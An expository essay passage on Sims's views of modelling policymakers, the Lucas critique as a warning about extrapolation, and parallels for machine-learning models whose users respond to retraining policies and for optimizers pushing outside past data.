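The people who choose a policy are also part of the system. In his Nobel lecture, *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects*, Sims (2011) criticizes Haavelmo for leaving them out. Haavelmo's 1943 model had no equation for what the government does, so to study a policy he dropped the accounting rule that income equals consumption plus investment and assumed that the government could set income at any level. Sims says this set a bad example. The builders of a 1960s American model with about 150 equations also treated policy as something outside the economy that they could adjust freely.

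Sims argues that a model should include equations for how policymakers behave. The model then gives probabilities for a choice that the policymaker feels free to make. Sims resolves this apparent paradox by saying that probabilities describe what somebody doesn't know. The public can assign probabilities to next month's interest rate, while the central banker who sets the rate doesn't regard the decision as random. Grossman included economists as well, by treating policy advice as part of the process that a model should describe.

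Machine learning has the same gap. A bank that retrains its model every January follows a policy, and borrowers can respond to that policy as well as to the current model. If they know the bank uses data from December, they can behave well in December and do as they like for the rest of the year. A response model that covers only reactions to the bank's current model would miss this.

*Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (Sims 1982) also suggests a way to use a model without finding anything that stays fixed forever. Sims thought most policy changes were swings of a political pendulum, which the public understands to be reversible, and that permanent changes in the policy rule were rare. A long record of such swings already includes people's responses to them, so an economist can predict the effects of another ordinary swing without knowing how people form their expectations. Sims saw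 the Lucas critique as a special case of the familiar warning that statistical models become unreliable far outside the conditions that produced their data.

It is not always obvious when a policy is outside those conditions. Sims gives the example of a policy variable that usually changes by about 3 percent a quarter, independently of earlier quarters. A sudden change of 25 percent would clearly be unusual, but so would twelve increases of 3 percent in a row, although each is ordinary by itself. Independent changes of that size would typically add up to about 10 percent over twelve quarters, while these add up to 36 percent.

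Sims's approach is reasonable for a central bank that mostly repeats what earlier governments have tried. It gives less protection against an optimizer, which has a reason to try something new whenever the model predicts a higher score for it. A designer can limit the optimizer to actions that are common in past data, though it will then miss some real improvements. But a limit on single actions would allow all twelve increases, so the designer would also have to limit sequences of actions.
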